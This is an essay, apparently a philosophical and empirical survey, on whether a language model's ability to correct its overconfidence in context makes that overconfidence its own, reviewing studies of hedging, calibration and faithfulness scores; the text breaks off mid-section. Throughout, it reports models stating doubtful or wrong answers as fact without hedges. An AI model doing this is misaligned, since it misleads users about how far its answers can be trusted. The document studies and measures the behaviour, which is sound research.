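# Does a language model's ability to correct its overconfidence make the overconfidence its own?

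## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often present doubtful answers as fact. When a user challenges an answer or asks how sure the model is, the model often softens its wording or gives a modest percentage. Many philosophers of responsibility connect what belongs to a person with what that person can revise in response to reasons. The question is whether a model's ability to correct its overconfidence likewise makes the overconfidence more its own. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether an error stated as fact counts against the model or only against the company that trained it.

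Suppose a user asks a model what year two minor principalities signed an obscure fishing treaty. The model answers 1764, with no qualification. When the user asks how sure it is, the model says "about 50%". The next day the user asks the original question in a new conversation, and the model again answers 1764 with no qualification.

The first answer has a *confident style*, meaning wording that presents an answer as settled. Words like "definitely" aren't necessary for this. A bare statement with no hedge is enough, a hedge being a word or phrase that softens a statement, such as "somewhat" or "possibly" (the examples come from *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk). The model's *default* is how it words its answers when nobody has asked about uncertainty or challenged it, which covers both the first answer and the one the next day. The drop to "about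 50%" is an *in-context correction*: a change in expressed confidence within one conversation, with the model's weights unchanged. Weights are the numerical values that training sets and that determine how the model turns input text into output text. Nothing the user typed altered them. The correction depended on the words in that conversation, and the next day's conversation began without those words. (Some products carry notes from one chat to the next. Assume that this one doesn't.)

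The flat wording of the treaty answer is typical. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. It classed only 2.1% of the wrong answers as "assertive," so emphatic wording was rare even among the unhedged errors.

### Why training favours confident answers

Part of the explanation is how developers score models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students facing hard exam questions, because most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − λ(1 − *p*) from answering, so answering beats abstaining whenever *p* is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and answering the treaty question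 would have about the same expected reward as abstaining. With λ = 100 the threshold is about 99%. The standard correct-or-wrong reward amounts to λ = 0, which lowers the threshold to zero, so the model does best by always answering. This explains guessing better than it explains tone, because a grader who checks only the year gives "1764" and "possibly 1764" the same mark. A confident tone more plausibly comes from the stage of training in which human raters compare pairs of answers. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices, and developers then train the language model to score well on those predictions. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns to score answers the same way. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes the result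 as systems that "default to assertion". Both papers rely on earlier work for the claim about raters, and a preference among raters doesn't by itself show how much of a particular model's default it produced.

A causal explanation of this kind doesn't settle whether the overconfidence is the model's own. Upbringing explains much about people's habits too, but we usually still consider those habits their own.

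### Two kinds of responsibility

*Ownership* is the relation that makes a disposition the agent's own and not merely something that happens in the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) entry contrasts choosing to pick up a cup of coffee with having one's heart beat. Both occur in the person's body, but only the choice is something the person does. The line is harder to draw for dispositions. A habit of interrupting people seems to belong to someone in a way that a stammer doesn't, even if the person chose neither.

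Ownership matters partly because it supports judgments of responsibility. In 1996, the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility. *Attributability* means that conduct expresses the agent and can count for or against it. *Accountability* is responsibility in the further sense that others may fairly blame or sanction the agent.

Watson illustrates attributability with a friend who betrays her ideals by choosing a dull, secure job over a riskier and more enriching one. An observer can call the choice cowardly, and the criticism applies to her because the choice shows what she cares about. But she may owe nobody an apology, since how she runs her career is her own business. Watson still treats this as a kind of responsibility because, when what I do flows from my values and ends, my activities are "inescapably my own: I am committed to them" (quoted in Luvisotto, *Two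 Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*).

Accountability involves other people's demands. Sanctions are a burden, so we have to ask whether it is fair to impose them. According to Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Watson concludes that the agent must have had a reasonable opportunity, direct or indirect, to avoid breaking the standard. Levy illustrates indirect opportunity with a doctor who harms patients because she lacks the skill to do better. She has no excuse if she knew what the role required and could have declined it.

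Attributability requires much less control. Conduct that expresses a person's attitude can be theirs even if they never controlled how they came to have that attitude. Lack of control matters only when it breaks the link between the conduct and the person's values, as when hypnosis or a neuroscientist's interference produces the behaviour.

In the treaty case, attributability depends on whether the flat "1764" expresses something the model stands for, such as consistently valuing decisive answers over accurate ones. Accountability depends on whether the model had a fair opportunity to word the answer differently, so that a misled user could reasonably blame it. The reply "about 50%" is most obviously relevant to accountability, because it is some evidence that the model could have given a better answer.

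Correction can also be used to argue for attributability, which gives the idea under examination much of its appeal. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon holds that people are responsible for their *judgment-sensitive attitudes*, those which an ideally rational person has when, and only when, she judges that there is sufficient reason for them. We can sensibly ask someone to justify her political views but not her height, because only the views depend on what she takes to be good reasons. If a model's wording changes when there is a reason to change it, the wording starts to look more like a political view than like height.

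Philosophers disagree about whether attributability and accountability, Watson's two faces of responsibility, are both really forms of responsibility. Scanlon and Angela Smith think only attributability is, and Scanlon treats further questions about control as questions about the fairness of sanctions. Levy takes the opposite view, arguing that an agent can be bad without being blameworthy. His example is Phineas Gage, a sober and hardworking man who became dissolute and anti-social after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. Levy says the change made Gage disagreeable but not blameworthy. Luvisotto defends keeping both notions and complains that writers on responsibility for *beliefs* have looked almost entirely at accountability, because they tie responsibility for a belief to some control over it and some capacity or fair opportunity to revise it. The same problem arises for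 a language model if the only evidence is its capacity to revise. That capacity might establish that the model had a fair opportunity to answer better while leaving it unclear whether the overconfident answer expressed anything about the model.

### Guidance control

The most developed theory linking responsibility to reasons comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, summarises it by distinguishing two kinds of control. An agent has *regulative control* if it could have done something else. It can have *guidance control*, which means guiding what it does, even without that ability, and Fischer and Ravizza hold that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. Conduct shows guidance control when it comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive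 to reasons. They extend the account from actions to omissions, character traits and emotions, so it could cover a standing disposition such as a model's default.

A *mechanism*, in this theory, is the process that produces the conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with a story about Frank Zappa playing the banjo. A demon would force him to continue if he showed any sign of stopping, but he shows none, so the demon never acts. Frank could not have stopped, but his playing may still have been responsive to reasons. The test is whether the same process, with the demon removed, would lead him to switch to guitar if Jimi Hendrix walked in and asked him to. If it would, that is evidence that the process was responsive to reasons all along.

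The hypothetical request counts only as evidence about the actual process. In the treaty case, the reply "about 50%" matters to the flat answer only to the extent that it reveals something about the process that produced that answer. If the question "how sure are you?" starts a quite different process, the reply shows what that other process can do.

A moderately responsive mechanism lies between two extremes. A mechanism that responded to every good reason would never produce knowing wrongdoing, so requiring one for responsibility would excuse every knowing wrongdoer. A mechanism that responded only to a single bizarre reason would be too erratic to count as moderately responsive. The theory also separates recognising reasons from acting on them, and its test for recognising them is stricter.

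Guidance control requires that the mechanism be the agent's own as well as responsive to reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza give ownership a separate test. The supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* entry explains that Fischer's earlier theory had no ownership condition, which left it open to cases in which someone installs a perfectly reasons-responsive mechanism in another person. In Alfred Mele's example, others brainwash Beth overnight, without her knowledge, into a near copy of Ann, a quite different woman. The next day Beth weighs reasons much as Ann does and would change her mind where Ann would. Yet Ann's values seem to be hers in a way that Beth's new ones are not, and testing how the two women respond to reasons that day would not reveal this difference.

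Fischer and Ravizza conclude that ownership depends on history, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if a heat lamp could produce an identical one. On their theory, an agent comes to own a mechanism by *taking responsibility* for it, which involves acquiring certain beliefs about itself in an appropriate way. So evidence that a model's default is responsive to reasons is not yet evidence that the model owns it in their sense. A model with a highly responsive default might be in Ann's position or in Beth's.

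Other philosophers reject the appeal to history. Harry Frankfurt held that if a manipulator gives a person a whole new character, she is still responsible for the choices that result from it. But Frankfurt doesn't base ownership on responsiveness either. His test is whether the person acts on the desire she wants to act on, and a willing addict can pass it even though her craving is irresistible.

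### Whether a model is a candidate at all

These theories describe people, and a language model may not be capable of being responsible for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* entry discusses a much simpler artificial agent, a program that plays the Atari game Space Invaders. The program adjusts its moves to the situation and has information about what each move will achieve, so it might seem to meet the usual control and knowledge requirements for responsibility. Yet it would be absurd to praise it for saving the Earth's cities. The entry suggests that the program might lack long-term projects, a moral sense, consciousness, or control over its own aims. People dispute whether current language models have enough of these to be responsible.

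The question about overconfidence is therefore conditional. If a model can own any disposition, does its ability to correct its confidence bear on whether its overconfidence is its own? A reader who doubts that any present model can own a disposition can still ask what would follow if one could.

Some theorists think that control over one's aims, the last item on the list, requires only an ability to criticise and revise them, so correction can seem to provide that control. In the treaty case, however, the model revised its stated confidence in a date, which is different from revising whatever aim or habit led to the flat wording. Its flat answer the next day suggests that the habit survived.

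### The argument

The case for treating correctable overconfidence as more the model's own has three premises:

1. The model can correct its expressed confidence in context.
2. This ability shows that the process behind its default is responsive to reasons.
3. A disposition that comes from a reasons-responsive process is more the agent's own than one the agent cannot revise.

Therefore the overconfident default is more the model's own than it would be if the model could not correct it.

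The conclusion is comparative, so someone can accept it and still deny that the model fully owns its default or deserves blame for it. Each step of the argument can also fail separately. A model that answered "about 50%" to every question, even one about the capital of France, would be changing its tone without correcting anything. A real correction might come from a process that plays no part in the default. The step from responsiveness to ownership also needs a defence, which Fischer and Ravizza don't provide because they treat the two as distinct. Scanlon's contrast between political views and height is a more natural source of support.

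The evidence could support any of three verdicts. The ability to correct overconfidence might make it more the model's own, because a model that can weigh its confidence when a user asks isn't simply stuck with the flat answer. It might make no difference, if the ability to produce "about 50%" on request is no evidence of why the model wrote a bare "1764". Or it might make the overconfidence less the model's own. Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who hates his craving and fights it but always loses, and the craving seems less his own because he opposes it. If a model's considered reply similarly opposed its flat answer, the correction would be a reason to regard the overconfidence as foreign to the model. The verdict may also differ between attributability, which depends on whether the answer expresses the agent, and accountability, which depends on whether the agent had a fair chance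 to answer better.

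## Measuring the default and testing whether the model hedges accurately on request

The argument's first premise is that a model can correct its expressed confidence in context. Testing this requires measuring how confidently the model words its answers when nobody has mentioned uncertainty, and then checking whether asking it to hedge makes it soften only the doubtful ones.

### Establishing the default

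*Wrong with Confidence* examined how models hedge when nobody asks them to. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers, which left them less freedom to pick the analysis with the most striking result. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each question had a complete version and a version with its main subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

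About three-quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge, and the share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The wording carried some information, since the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, but a reader could do little with that difference. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a signal separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more hesitant wording than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. The wording scored 0.56, on a scale where a useless signal gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

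The models' wording changed little when they guessed at answers to incomplete questions. They asked for clarification or declined to answer these questions about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on the complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

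The headline figure probably overstates the problem a little. The raters put "likely" and "generally" in the same middle category as a plain statement, so some of the "unhedged" answers contained weak hedges.

A larger reservation is that the study may not have measured the models' default behavior. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning or set it to the lowest available level, and every question came with a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the user's message, asking the models to answer "accurately and concisely". A request for concision may well discourage a model from adding "but I'm not certain". *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) have the same weakness, because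 their baseline prompts ask for an answer of at most one sentence.

A model always produces text under some prompt and settings, so its default is relative to them. A tester can ask the same questions under several ordinary conditions: with no system prompt, with a real product's system prompt, with room for a long answer, and with reasoning on and off. If the unhedged wording persists under all of them, it is reasonable to treat it as a disposition of the model. If it disappears as soon as the model has room for a second sentence, much of the overconfidence came from the request for brevity.

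### Estimating internal confidence

*Wrong with Confidence* compared the models' wording with whether their answers were correct, not with whether the models were internally uncertain. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may have no internal sign of uncertainty about it. If so, its firm wording matches its internal state even though the statement is false. Firmly worded answers given with low internal confidence matter more to the argument about ownership, because the model then had information that could have changed the wording.

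The usual way to estimate internal confidence is to ask the same question many times. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a shaky answer tends to change from one attempt to the next. Yona and colleagues sampled 20 further answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the original:

internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ answers sampled)

If the model answers the treaty question 20 more times and names a year other than 1764 in 10 of them, its internal confidence in 1764 is 0.5. The reply "about 50%" would match that confidence, but "1764" with no hedge would not.

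Consistency is only a stand-in for confidence, and other estimates can give different results. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a large study of hedging on request, compared consistency across repeated samples with the probability the model gives to its answer's exact words, the probability that it outputs "true" when shown its own answer, and the percentage it states when asked. GPT-4o-mini's wording matched repeated sampling better than any of the other estimates. On the scale explained below, where 1 is a perfect match, its hedged answers to questions about obscure people and works scored 0.57 against sampling, 0.44 against word probabilities and 0.36 against the stated percentage.

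Liu and colleagues left the other estimates out of their main experiments, and they give the poor match with wording as a reason. That is a little worrying, because choosing the estimate of internal confidence that best matches the wording will tend to make the models' hedging look more accurate. Sampling could still be a good estimate, but a finding of accurate hedging would be more convincing if it held under two different estimates.

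### Scoring the match between wording and confidence

The comparison also needs a number for how confident the wording sounds. Yona and colleagues call it *decisiveness* and define it as the probability a reader would give a claim, judging only by the answer's phrasing. The answer "1764" with no hedge has a decisiveness of 1. In a survey that several of these studies use, people took "probably" to mean about 0.69 and "about even" to mean about 0.51. Surveying readers about thousands of answers is impractical, so the researchers have another language model assign the numbers.

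Their *faithfulness* score subtracts the average gap between wording and internal confidence from 1:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

The score penalises needless hedging as much as missing hedging. An answer loses 0.45 if its internal confidence is 0.95 and its decisiveness is 0.5, or if those values are swapped.

An invented example with five answers shows how the score behaves, and also where it misleads.

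| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Flat answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Blanket hedge | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Tracking hedge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.95 |

With flat answers, the gaps are 0.05, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. They average 0.37, so the score is 0.63. A *tracking hedge* is stronger where internal confidence is lower. In this example, it leaves gaps of at most 0.1 and scores 0.95.

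A *blanket hedge* is the same softened tone on every answer, whatever the model's internal confidence. It raises the score from 0.63 to 0.77 because a moderate tone is never very far from any level of confidence. But it doesn't distinguish answer 1 from answer 5, and it makes answer 1 worse by presenting something nearly certain as little better than a coin toss.

So a tester also needs a measure of association, which shows whether more confident wording goes with higher internal confidence. A simple one checks whether the wording puts each pair of answers in the right order. The five answers make ten pairs. The tracking hedge orders nine correctly and ties on one, since answers 1 and 2 both get 0.9. Flat answers and the blanket hedge tie on all ten.

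The plain average also depends on how easy the questions are. If a model never hedges, its score equals its average internal confidence, so it can score higher by answering easier questions in the same tone. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bands of internal confidence, average the scores within each band, and weight the bands equally. On this adjusted score, a model that never hedges gets 0.5.

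*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) treats 0.5 as the mark of wording that is independent of confidence, and reports that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. It would be natural to conclude that anything above 0.5 shows some tracking. That conclusion is mistaken, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a model words every answer at the same level *d*, and its internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A fraction *d* of the answers have confidence below *d*, and their average gap is *d*/2. The remaining 1 − *d* have an average gap of (1 − *d*)/2. The score is therefore

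1 − [*d*² + (1 − *d*)²]/2

This gives 0.5 for flat answers (*d* = 1), about 0.71 for a model that adds "probably" to every answer (*d* = 0.69), and 0.75 for a constant "about even". A model could therefore reach the top of the range reported for leading systems by adding "probably" to every answer.

The adjusted score still works well for detecting a flat default. Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini on two sets of factual questions. Without an instruction about uncertainty, the models produced no hedges, and their scores fell between 0.52 and 0.57. Sampling showed that they were often unsure. Even the models with the highest internal confidence averaged only about 0.8 on the harder question set. These were the leading models of early 2024, but the result provides evidence, missing from *Wrong with Confidence*, that the flat wording persisted on answers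 the models did not give consistently.

### Asking the models to hedge

Yona and colleagues then told the models that, if uncertain, they should "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer." On the harder question set, Gemini Ultra's score rose from 0.54 to 0.70 and GPT-4's from 0.53 to 0.58. GPT-4 reached 0.63 when the prompt also contained examples of well-hedged answers. For most other combinations of model and question set, the instruction changed the score by a few hundredths or not at all.

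In a more revealing test, the researchers also plotted decisiveness against internal confidence for two of the best-scoring combinations and found only a weak correlation. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and flatly stated others that they gave inconsistently. Gemini Ultra's 0.70, the best result in the study, is about what a model would achieve by adding "probably" to every answer.

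The method is unfair to the models in one way. Yona and colleagues left out questions that a model declined to answer, because there was no claim to score. Refusals rose from about 1% to 10% when the models were told to hedge. Saying "I don't know" is sensible when one would probably get the question wrong, but the models get no credit for it.

MetaFaith extended the experiment to 16 models and ten datasets, covering science, mathematics and commonsense reasoning as well as factual recall. Liu and colleagues compared asking a bare question with adding one of four short requests. One was the instruction Yona and colleagues had used, and the others asked the model to hedge in line with its "GENUINE internal confidence", to convey confidence as a human would, or to go by its own perception. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best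 request for each dataset. No wording was consistently best, and because the researchers chose the best request after seeing the results, a user could expect a smaller improvement from any single request.

(A flat answerer can score below 0.5 if a dataset yields few answers at the higher levels of internal confidence. For the same reason, a blanket hedge won't score exactly 0.75 on every dataset.)

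#### A shy personality and a prompt to reflect

If models hedged accurately only because they were acting timid, telling them to be timid should work as well as telling them to consult their confidence. MetaFaith contains a rough version of this comparison. One of its 12 more elaborate prompts told the model that it was an assistant "with a shy and bashful personality" and should express caution and humility. Liu and colleagues added this prompt to the basic instruction to hedge and tested five models on three sets of factual questions.

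It barely changed the average score, which fell from 0.59 to 0.55 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 0.57 to 0.54 for GPT-4o-mini. The score rose from 0.58 to 0.62 for a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen and didn't change for two versions of Meta's Llama. Prompts that asked the model to work through its confidence in steps did better, with gains of up to 0.07.

The prompts that give MetaFaith its name went further by drawing on *metacognition*, the psychological term for awareness and regulation of one's own thinking. Liu and colleagues used some of these prompts to tell the model to reflect on its uncertainty before answering, and others to tell it that it had "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning that it could accurately detect how confident it was. The most successful prompts combined this claim with a list of phrases and their numerical meanings, such as "almost certain" for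 0.92 and "highly unlikely" for 0.11. To keep the results from depending on one phrasing, Liu and colleagues had two other language models write 20 versions of each type of prompt.

They also tested the list without the claim about metacognition. The table gives average scores on the questions about obscure people and works. Every prompt includes the basic instruction to hedge. Two figures appear where the two sets of prompt versions gave slightly different results.

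| Model | Basic instruction only | With list of phrases | With claim about metacognition | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |

The list alone produces more than half of the full improvement in every model, and adding the claim about metacognition contributes a further 0.03 to 0.07. These figures support a weaker conclusion than that of Liu and colleagues, who conclude that the metacognitive framing is crucial. The list also helps for a reason that has little to do with self-knowledge. It gives the model a rough guide to how the scorer will read each phrase, because its numbers come from the same survey that the researchers used to check their scoring of decisiveness.

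The contrast with the shy prompt can't establish that a timid manner produces blanket hedging while reflection produces hedging that tracks the model's internal confidence. No score in the table is higher than the 0.75 that a constant "about even" would get if internal confidence were evenly spread. The shy prompt's low scores don't show that it produced a blanket hedge either. A strong blanket hedge would have scored well above 0.55, so the models may have stayed close to their usual tone. The shy prompt also wasn't purely an instruction to sound timid, since it included an instruction to make hesitance clear *if* the model was uncertain.

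In an example from MetaFaith, GPT-4o-mini's hedging seems to track its uncertainty. Asked who wrote *The Wars*, it answered "Timothy Findley" without hedging and gave the same name when sampled again. Asked who wrote the screenplay for *Partner*, it answered "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar", and further samples produced a string of other names. The correct answer was Bernardo Bertolucci. A correction on request should produce this pattern, but the researchers picked the example to illustrate good alignment.

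For each of the 16 models, Liu and colleagues also correlated average decisiveness with average internal confidence across datasets, under the bare question and the four short requests. Only two models showed a correlation clearly different from zero, which is discouraging. These figures compare averages for whole datasets, so they mainly show whether a model hedges more on the kinds of question it is less sure about. For the metacognitive prompts, the study relied on the faithfulness score, accuracy and human preferences. Three graduate students preferred the metacognitive answers to those from the basic instruction in 83% of comparisons, which is good evidence that the hedging reads better but weaker evidence that the model hedges the answers that need it.

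Part of the weak association may come from poor measurement. Liu and colleagues found that the method Yona and colleagues had used to score decisiveness produced ratings that correlated with human ratings at only 0.21. Their own method reached 0.67. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which applies the faithfulness measure to the individual steps of a model's reasoning, reports 0.88 for short answers with a newer judge. Random scoring errors make a real association look weaker than it is, so the early finding that models barely track their uncertainty may be too pessimistic.

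### Better results when the test is correctness

Tao and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They compared a plain question with the same question plus an almost word-for-word copy of the hedging instruction from Yona and colleagues. To score the wording, they collected human confidence ratings for many kinds of hedged sentences and trained a small model on such ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the earlier method.

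They compared expressed confidence with whether the answer was correct, using two measures. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between how confident the answers sound and how often they are right. A model that always sounds 100% sure and is right 40% of the time has an ECE of 0.6. The *AUROC* is the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one. The following results come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be difficult.

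| Model | ECE by default | ECE when told to hedge | AUROC by default | AUROC when told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
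| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

A fall in the ECE, like a rise in faithfulness, doesn't prove that a model is hedging selectively. If a model is right 40% of the time and expresses 40% confidence in every answer, its ECE is zero, but users can't tell from its hedges which answers to trust. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, because every answer has the same confidence. The rise in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore much better evidence of selective hedging than the faithfulness scores are.

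Some of that rise may come from refusals. Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence when calculating the AUROC, so a model that declines questions it would have got wrong will raise its score without hedging any answers. Declining is still useful to users when the model is uncertain. But the argument about ownership concerns a disposition to word answers in a certain way, so it matters whether the model changed its wording or stopped answering.

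Comparing hedges with correctness also doesn't show how the model decides when to hedge. A model could learn that it often gets questions about obscure treaties wrong and hedge on all of them, regardless of how stable its answer to a particular question is. This would help users and raise the AUROC, but it would be closer to following a rule about topics than to reporting its own state.

Tao and colleagues infer that the models are aware of their uncertainty but need explicit prompting to express it. That fits Claude Sonnet 4 fairly well but GPT-5 badly, since the instruction hardly changed either of GPT-5's figures. This evidence doesn't show that GPT-5 is incapable of hedging accurately, though. When Tao and colleagues let it use about 1,000 extra tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) of reasoning per question, its wording improved substantially, both by default and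 on request. Because the default improved too, any description of what a model does by default should include its reasoning settings.

On an easier set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, the hedges of GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 separated right answers from wrong ones less well than on SimpleQA. With the instruction, GPT-5 mini's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.60 and Qwen3's from 0.53 to 0.62. These are real improvements, but a user who used the hedges to decide which answers to check would still often check right answers and miss wrong ones.

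### Whether different hedges mean different things

A possible defence of the models is that researchers are reading their hedges by human standards. A model might use "perhaps" where a person would say "almost certainly", and do so consistently. Its hedges would then track its internal confidence in a private code. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. (Both researchers had also worked on MetaFaith.)

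They instructed the models to use a hedge when uncertain, and estimated internal confidence by repeated sampling. For each hedge, they then calculated the average internal confidence of the sentences in which the model used it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, its average is 0.8. This average doesn't depend on what a human reader would take "I think" to mean. If a model uses hedges as a consistent code for its confidence, different hedges should have clearly different averages.

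The averages were close together. Liu and Cohan measured their spread by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model's hedges had a mean of 0.8, a coefficient of 0.08 would give a standard deviation of about 0.06. The models' internal confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1, so the averages weren't close just because a model was equally confident in every answer. Larger models used each hedge more consistently within a task, but they didn't distinguish the hedges from one another more sharply.

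The models did better at the cruder task of deciding whether to hedge at all. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by average internal confidence, with "no hedge" included as an item, and checked whether the ranking stayed the same across datasets. The rankings agreed well for most models. When they removed the unhedged answers, the agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, so much of the original agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

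That result still allows a modest kind of correction. A model that says "I think" on its shakier answers and nothing on its firmer ones gives the user some information, even if it uses "I think" and "possibly" interchangeably. The treaty answer would need only this kind of correction. Such a correction would not support a claim that the model can put into words *how* unsure it is.

Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt like MetaFaith's on four models, and the hedges became harder to tell apart. The coefficient fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. It also fell for the two Qwen models. We would expect this if the prompt moves the model's wording towards the middle of the scale without matching it more closely to individual answers. The result isn't conclusive, because the coefficient gives rare hedges as much weight as common ones, so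 a prompt that introduces many near-synonyms could lower it. But it makes the improvement that MetaFaith reports much weaker evidence of tracking.

### What a successful correction would look like

Before saying that a model can correct its style on request, a tester should find answers that need correcting, meaning answers that the model states without hedging under ordinary prompts but contradicts when sampled again under the same prompts. The tester should estimate the model's internal confidence before asking it to hedge, because the request itself could make the answers less stable. Low confidence that appears only after the request is not evidence that the earlier answer was overconfident.

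The request should then make the model word its unstable answers less confidently and leave the stable ones largely unchanged. If the model now says "possibly 1764", it should still name Paris as the capital of France without qualification. The tester should check that the model gives the same answers as before, since a model that switches from 1764 to "probably 1781" has changed its answer as well as its tone. The tester should also count refusals separately, so that they aren't left out of the results or mistaken for hedges.

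A simple check for blanket hedging is to shuffle the decisiveness values randomly among the answers and recalculate the faithfulness score. In the invented example, this lowers the tracking hedge's score from 0.95 to an average of 0.72. The blanket hedge's score stays at 0.77 because its decisiveness values are all the same. The size of the drop shows how much of the score depends on matching the right hedge to the right answer. The check also allows for datasets in which internal confidence is unevenly spread.

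The tester should also compare the request with one that asks only for a cautious tone, without mentioning how sure the model is. If both requests soften the same answers by the same amount, mentioning confidence made no difference. The pattern should also hold for new questions and different wordings of the request, because a model that hedges accurately in response to one carefully optimised prompt has shown a much narrower ability than the premise suggests.

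None of these studies meets all of these conditions. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 come closest, since its hedges and refusals together separated right answers from wrong ones well on a hard set of questions, but Tao and colleagues did not check them against the model's internal confidence. For GPT-5 with the same instruction, there is almost no evidence for the first premise. The premise is therefore best stated for a particular model with particular settings, and as a matter of degree. Some models can hedge more selectively when asked, though most of these do so only roughly, and a higher faithfulness score alone doesn't show that a model has done so.

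## Testing whether the model corrects itself under challenge and on reflection

A request to hedge specifies the change the user wants. The first premise would have more support if models also lowered their confidence where it was too high without being told what to change. They might do this when a user challenges the answer ("Are you sure? I thought it was 1781"), when a user asks them to reconsider without suggesting that anything is wrong ("Check that before I use it"), or when they begin to reflect on their own, for example by writing "that may have been a different treaty" in their reasoning before answering.

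These triggers give the model different amounts of help. A challenge is evidence that an answer is wrong if people dispute wrong answers more often than right ones, but it also adds social pressure, and a model could become less confident just by deferring to the user. An instruction to reconsider removes most of that pressure but still prompts the model to check at a particular moment. When the model starts reflecting on its own, it has neither the pressure nor the prompt, so any improvement is evidence that it can correct itself without help. Only this kind of reflection could have changed the original treaty answer, because nobody had mentioned confidence when the model wrote "1764".

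### Confidence before and after a challenge

Chatbots seem both to stand by wrong answers and to drop right ones at the first objection. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) looked for both faults in one experiment, reported in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then gave it an answer supposedly from another language model, along with that model's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could choose its answer and its stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. When asking for the final answer, they showed Gemma its own first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

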